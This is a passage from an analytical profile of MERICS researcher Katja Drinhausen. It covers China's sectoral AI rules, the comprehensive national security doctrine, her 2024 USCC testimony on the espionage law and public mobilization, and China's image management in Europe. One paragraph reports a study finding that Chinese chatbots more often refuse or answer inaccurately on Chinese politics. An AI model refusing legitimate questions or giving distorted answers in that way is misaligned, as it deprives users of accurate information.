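AI appears in Drinhausen's work as one tool or industry among several. In 2021 Drinhausen and Lee wrote that the authorities were encouraging AI-driven policing and hoped to use AI to predict risks. The August 2024 article on the Third Plenum presented AI as one way Beijing hoped to overcome the economy's productivity problems. In October 2025 Drinhausen named AI and clean energy as examples of industries the leadership wanted to foster. These are brief remarks in longer analyses, and none discusses a particular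 AI regulation.

Later events can test one of them, the 2021 forecast that new restrictions would fall mainly on private companies. China has since regulated AI one use at a time:

| Year issued | Subject | Main duties |
|---|---|---|
| 2021 | Recommendation algorithms, which choose what users see | Register influential algorithms and let users switch off personal recommendations |
| 2022 | Synthetic content, including deepfakes | Label it |
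| 2023 | Generative AI services for the public | Use lawful training data, label output and delete illegal content |

The drafters of the 2023 rules exempted AI that organisations use only internally, so as not to slow its adoption, according to The China Project's *China sets restrictions on generative AI, but leaves room for innovation*. More detailed labelling rules followed in September 2025, requiring both visible labels and hidden ones in a file's data. Amendments to the Cybersecurity Law added provisions on AI in January 2026. On 10 April 2026, China's internet regulator (the Cyberspace Administration) and four other agencies issued rules for AI companions, chatbots built for emotionally intense conversation, according to European Chinese Law Research Hub's *Regulation of AI*. CEPA's *China walks perilous AI tightrope* notes that China has so far avoided a general AI law like the European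 Union's.

Most of these duties fall on companies that offer services to the public, much as Drinhausen and Lee expected. This also resembles the approach they described for social media, in which the state sets the limits and companies enforce them. The Carnegie Endowment (2023) identified information control as a central goal of the first three sets of rules, though it was working from a draft of the third.

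Others have studied how such controls affect chatbots. In a study published in *PNAS Nexus* and reported by Euronews (2026), researchers asked models from China and elsewhere more than 100 questions about Chinese politics. The Chinese models were more likely to refuse or to answer inaccurately. Wang (2026), in *PRC State-centric AI Governance Weakens Protection of Rights*, warns that the controls will spread as people in other countries adopt the models. Wang also criticises China's AI diplomacy for stressing state sovereignty without offering commitments on rights. In July 2026 China launched the World AI Cooperation Organization in Shanghai and offered developing countries 5,000 training places, according to CISS's *From Shanghai to the World* (2026).

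Drinhausen has no known public statements on chatbot censorship, China's AI diplomacy, AI alignment (making AI systems act as people intend) or catastrophic risk from AI. Her closest remark came in October 2025, when she said that China would pursue international cooperation on the Party's terms, but she was speaking of cooperation in general.

Other people at MERICS do most of the work on AI. MERICS's *Digital China* page lists AI as a field for Arcesati and Chang and semiconductors for Antonia Hmaidi, but lists neither for Drinhausen. Arcesati, Chang, Hmaidi and Kai von Carnap wrote *AI entanglements*, the institute's 2023 report on European-Chinese collaboration in AI. Its annex gives examples of joint research with Chinese police bodies, or institutions close to them, on biometric surveillance, a subject related to Drinhausen's own.

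In *China's drive toward self-reliance in artificial intelligence*, Chang, Arcesati and Hmaidi (2025) cover the subject of the 2021 chapter's last part in far more technical detail. They found that China was seeking independence at every level, from chips to language models. The state gave its heaviest support to semiconductors and left software frameworks, the basic tools for building AI models, to large technology companies. Arcesati also wrote about governing the most advanced AI models for a collection that the European Policy Centre (2025) coordinated, and about Xi's speech at the Shanghai AI conference in July 2026.

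## National security, public mobilization and control of information

China's leadership also officially counts AI and data among the 20 fields of national security. The list is part of comprehensive national security, a doctrine Xi introduced in 2014 that extends security beyond defence to fields such as the economy, technology and culture. Drinhausen explained how the doctrine works as a witness at the USCC's *Hearing on China's Stockpiling and Mobilization Measures for Competition and Conflict* on 13 June 2024.

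Drinhausen's main claim was that China's leadership now puts security first, although Xi speaks of balancing it with development. She saw this as a clear break with Deng Xiaoping, who led China in the 1980s and treated development as the precondition for Party leadership. The new approach relies on laws, Party institutions and the mobilization of ordinary citizens, and she argued that it had already done China serious harm.

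### From 11 fields to 20

Xi's original list had 11 fields: political, military, territorial, economic, cultural, social, technological, information, ecological, resource and nuclear security. Officials later added food, finance, overseas interests, space, the deep sea, the polar regions, biology, AI and data, according to the USCC's *China's New Measures for Control, Mobilization, and Resilience* (2024), a chapter of the annual report that followed the hearing. Political security, which means keeping the Party in power, ranks highest.

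Sources differ on when some fields joined the list. In *Greater risks, greater confidence*, Legarda and Drinhausen (2025) count finance, food, AI and data as additions since 2022. (Helena Legarda works on Chinese foreign relations at MERICS.) But Manoj Kewalramani, who studies China at the Takshashila Institution in India and testified alongside Drinhausen, quoted a *People's Daily* article from September 2021 that already named finance and AI. Drinhausen added that ministries and regions use further types of security in their own plans. With so many types, almost every official's job now involves security in some way.

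Beijing justifies the doctrine as a response to foreign hostility. In its first white paper on national security, published in May 2025, it blames the United States and the West for trying to contain China, interfering in its internal affairs and encouraging separatism in places like Xinjiang and Taiwan. It describes China as stable amid this turbulence and credits the doctrine. The complaint has some basis, since US export controls aim to hold back parts of China's technology sector. But foreign pressure does not explain why China's national security laws include one against defaming "heroes and martyrs".

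Drinhausen and Legarda had examined how the doctrine was changing policy at home and abroad in *"Comprehensive National Security" unleashed* (September 2022), drawing on Party texts, laws and institutions. They found that ideology had displaced pragmatism, because officials and citizens were learning to look for threats everywhere. In its announcement of the launch event, *Xi's "Comprehensive National Security" Framework*, MERICS called this the "securitization of everything". Securitization means treating an ordinary policy matter as a security threat that justifies exceptional measures. Drinhausen and Legarda expected the doctrine to matter even more in Xi's third term, and the laws that followed confirmed this.

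### The espionage law and a foreign company

The *People's Daily* counted 20 specialised security laws and 110 other laws and regulations with security clauses that China had drafted, passed or revised between 2015 and 2023. Drinhausen told the USCC that this was now a "very well-established legal canon". She singled out the revised espionage law, which took effect in July 2023, and the revised state secrets law, which took effect in May 2024. She said both changed what can count as an offence for foreign companies and for Chinese citizens who work with international organisations.

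The earlier espionage law protected state secrets and intelligence. The revised law adds other documents, data, materials and items related to "national security and interests", but does not define those interests. The state secrets law now also covers "work secrets", information that is not a state secret but could cause harm if leaked.

Suppose a European carmaker is choosing a battery supplier in China and hires a consultancy to interview former employees of several manufacturers about the companies' capacity, technology and state support. Under the old law, investigators who called this espionage had to argue that the consultants were seeking state secrets or "intelligence", a term that was already vague. Now they need only argue that the data relates to national security and interests, and the economy, technology and resources all officially count as fields of security. They can search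 the consultants' phones and computers and stop staff from leaving the country. The interviews may be lawful, but because its lawyers cannot be sure of that in advance, the carmaker may decide to do without them.

The risk predated the revised law. In March 2023, more than three months before it took effect, the authorities raided the Beijing office of the Mintz Group, an American firm that investigates companies for clients.

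Drinhausen thought the law discouraged researchers and consultancies, as well as spies, from using sources on the ground. Government information was also disappearing, and academic databases had lost some of their contents. She said Beijing was currently much more concerned about economic containment than about a military conflict. But the loss of information makes it harder for outsiders to study both, especially since training for civil emergencies can be useful in a flood or a war.

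### Party institutions

The Central National Security Commission, which Xi set up in 2014 and heads, coordinates this work across ministries. Provinces, districts and townships have their own commissions. In May 2023 the central commission approved guidelines on public security education and on a nationwide system to monitor risks and warn of them early.

Drinhausen doubted that the formal hierarchy showed where power lay. The Party's Political and Legal Affairs Commission, which oversees the police and courts, formally supplies information to the newer body, but it is better established and, in her judgement, has the stronger power base. She said that a serious crisis would test how the two work together.

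She also saw more officials with a security background around Xi, mostly from domestic security. The USCC report supports this with a count by Stanford researcher Guoguang Wu, who found that at least ten of the 15 newcomers to the Party's top bodies in 2022 had a national security background. But Wu's broad definition includes leaders who had advanced Xi's agenda of domestic repression or aggressive diplomacy, so the figure partly measures loyalty to Xi's programme.

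The long list of security fields means that local officials must watch for ever more kinds of threat and be able to show results. Drinhausen said this leads to "performative security", in which officials pursue the easiest targets and neglect the long-term stability of the economy and society.

### Enlisting the public

The Ministry of State Security, China's main civilian intelligence agency, used to avoid publicity. Drinhausen described its new public role as part of a broad appeal to citizens to detect threats and help prevent them. A hotline for reporting suspected spies opened in 2015, and in August 2023 the ministry added an online reporting platform to its account on WeChat, China's main messaging app. Since 2019 security agencies have honoured people who made useful reports. Events take place across the country every 15 April for National Security Education Day, which the authorities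 marked in 2024 by publishing a list of typical espionage cases.

Laws are making such campaigns permanent. The Patriotic Education Law, in force since January 2024, grew out of 2019 Party guidelines that called for "loving the party, loving the country, loving socialism". The National Defense Education Law, which the legislature revised three months after the hearing, requires primary schools to teach basic defence awareness and junior high schools to teach elementary knowledge and skills. Drinhausen also advised the commission to watch the militia units appearing in companies.

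This does not prove that people believe what they hear. Randall Schriver, a member of the commission, said that people under authoritarian rule are often the most sophisticated consumers of propaganda, and imagined "a fair amount of eye rolling". But one benefit that Drinhausen identified does not depend on belief. The campaigns create networks and channels of communication that the state can use in an emergency.

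### What security has cost China

Drinhausen's strongest example was zero-Covid, the policy of stopping every outbreak through lockdowns and mass testing. The leadership had presented it as proof that comprehensive national security worked. The policy required continued public mobilization and ended in huge economic losses, protests and lasting damage to public confidence. But the authorities learned from the protests of November 2022 how useful surveillance was. Cameras and phone data helped them disperse crowds, identify protesters and intimidate them for months, with far less visible force than in 1989.

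China had used economic coercion against Australia, Japan, Sweden and Lithuania. Drinhausen called this and its drive for self-reliance key reasons why the United States, the European Union and others began to reduce their exposure to China. Lithuania's case supports her argument. China blocked Lithuanian trade after a dispute over Taiwan in 2021, and in 2023 the EU adopted a law that lets it retaliate against such pressure. Her other European example, the tariffs on Chinese electric cars that the EU had announced the day before, is weaker because the EU based them on Chinese subsidies.

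In Drinhausen's account, the Party makes these problems worse because it cannot admit that its own policies cause unrest. It therefore blames Western interference and acts against it, which provokes other countries to respond. She called this a self-fulfilling prophecy, because their response seems to confirm the Party's suspicion.

She concluded that the costs had "not led to a rethinking in Beijing". That is true of the doctrine but too strong for individual policies, since the leadership dropped zero-Covid within weeks of the protests.

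Drinhausen then told her audience that other countries should not go down "the same rabbit hole of over securitization" as China. Before they restrict trade or contacts, they should decide what they want to achieve and what they will give up for it. They should also explain to China and the rest of the world how far a measure goes and under what conditions it would end. This is sensible advice, but it leaves governments with the hardest task, deciding which risks are serious enough to justify a restriction.

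### Kewalramani and the Commission

Kewalramani agreed that security had taken priority over development, though he had commented on MERICS's 2022 report at its launch, so his agreement was not wholly independent. But he put more weight on events abroad. He thought China's leaders sincerely believe that their external environment has worsened, mainly because of competition with the United States, and are not simply inventing a threat to rally the public. Drinhausen did not dispute that the belief was sincere, but thought it came partly from the Party's habit of blaming outsiders for trouble at home.

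The two witnesses also read Xi's calls to be "ready to struggle" slightly differently. Drinhausen said it was hard to tell whether these were meant to prepare people for economic hardship or for war, because struggle has always been part of the Party's vocabulary. Kewalramani thought they had much more to do with the economy than with Taiwan, but he warned that "extreme scenario thinking", in which officials are asked to imagine the worst, might also help China plan assertive moves. He recommended more research on China's red lines and more student exchanges and tourism, because hostility towards ordinary Chinese people strengthens the Party's story.

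The USCC report of November 2024 cites Drinhausen's testimony on security officials and the legal canon, and the 2022 report on the doctrine. The commission found no evidence that China was preparing for an imminent war, but judged the country significantly more prepared for one than five years earlier. Like Drinhausen, the commissioners noted that many measures serve several purposes, and they cautioned against premature conclusions about motives. Rather than repeat her advice on restraint, they asked Congress to order a classified assessment of whether US intelligence could detect preparations for conflict.

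### Discourse power and China's image in Europe

The Party also treats what foreigners say about China as something to manage. It wants more "discourse power", its term for the ability to shape how people talk about China and world affairs. In MERICS's *Image control*, Drinhausen, Ohlberg and colleagues (2023) asked how it pursues this in Europe. The other authors were Ivana Karásková and Grzegorz Stec. They used Chinese policy texts and documented cases from media, politics, business, civil society and universities, and found four methods that reinforce one another:

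| Method | Example |
|---|---|
| Promote a favourable image | Videos of landscapes and dancing Uyghurs in Xinjiang |
| Gather outside support | Offers of money to Czech students for posts backing China's fight against Covid-19 |
| Remove criticism and deter more | Threats of lawsuits over Adrian Zenz's research on Xinjiang |
| Limit what outsiders can learn | Refusing visas and blocking foreign access to databases |

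The report's discussion of the last method is its most useful contribution, because debate in Europe had focused on propaganda and the courting of elites. If journalists cannot visit a region and residents are afraid to talk to them, there is less independent information to set against official accounts. Chinese officials can then dismiss foreign reporting as ill-informed and offer guided tours instead. The espionage law has a similar effect on consultants and scholars, and China's sanctions on MERICS restrict the institute's own access.

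The authors give stronger evidence of what China does than of how well it works. They call Beijing "at least partially successful", mainly because governments and businesses hesitate to challenge it for fear of boycotts. But they also report that opinion of China had worsened across much of the EU, and that state media pages with millions of Facebook followers attracted very little engagement. They acknowledge that the extent of pressure on individual researchers is difficult to judge because the evidence often comes from confidential conversations.

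The authors expected generative AI to make propaganda cheaper and more natural, but thought strict rules on data and censorship might make it hard for Chinese companies to produce good enough English. Language is no longer much of an obstacle. Their other doubt, that officials who insist on fixed wording may not trust a chatbot's unscripted answers, remains more plausible. They thought China was more likely to use AI to mass-produce pleasant, apolitical content or to aggravate existing divisions in democracies.

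MERICS's *How China controls its image abroad* advised against blanket bans on Chinese media or contacts. Drinhausen later gave the USCC similar advice, warning against treating too many issues as security threats. The paper recommended clear labels on paid content, better records of interference and more EU money for independent journalism and research on China. MERICS could benefit from such funding, and the German Foreign Office paid for the project, according to the paper.

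### The white paper of 2025

Legarda and Drinhausen noticed a change of tone in Beijing's white paper. Earlier official statements had focused on growing risks, while this one expressed confidence that China could withstand them and even turn them to its advantage. They acknowledged that the confidence might be for show. They also pointed out that the paper praised China's partnership with Russia alongside its efforts for peace in Ukraine.

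Legarda and Drinhausen interpret the paper's statement that "not developing is the biggest threat" as a sign that the leadership now treats economic growth as a security matter in itself, though the statement seems to contradict Drinhausen's claim that security comes first. Political security still heads the list, but the security of overseas interests has moved up, and China's "development interests" are among the four red lines that Xi gave President Biden in late 2024. On this reading, a foreign tariff or export control can count as an attack on national security. China cited national security when it restricted rare earth exports in 2025.

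Legarda and Drinhausen expected Beijing to compromise less and make more use of laws that reach beyond its borders. Legarda has since described new rules of this kind in MERICS's *China is "securitizing" its economy*. Under these rules, foreign companies may face Chinese countermeasures for obeying their own governments' export controls.
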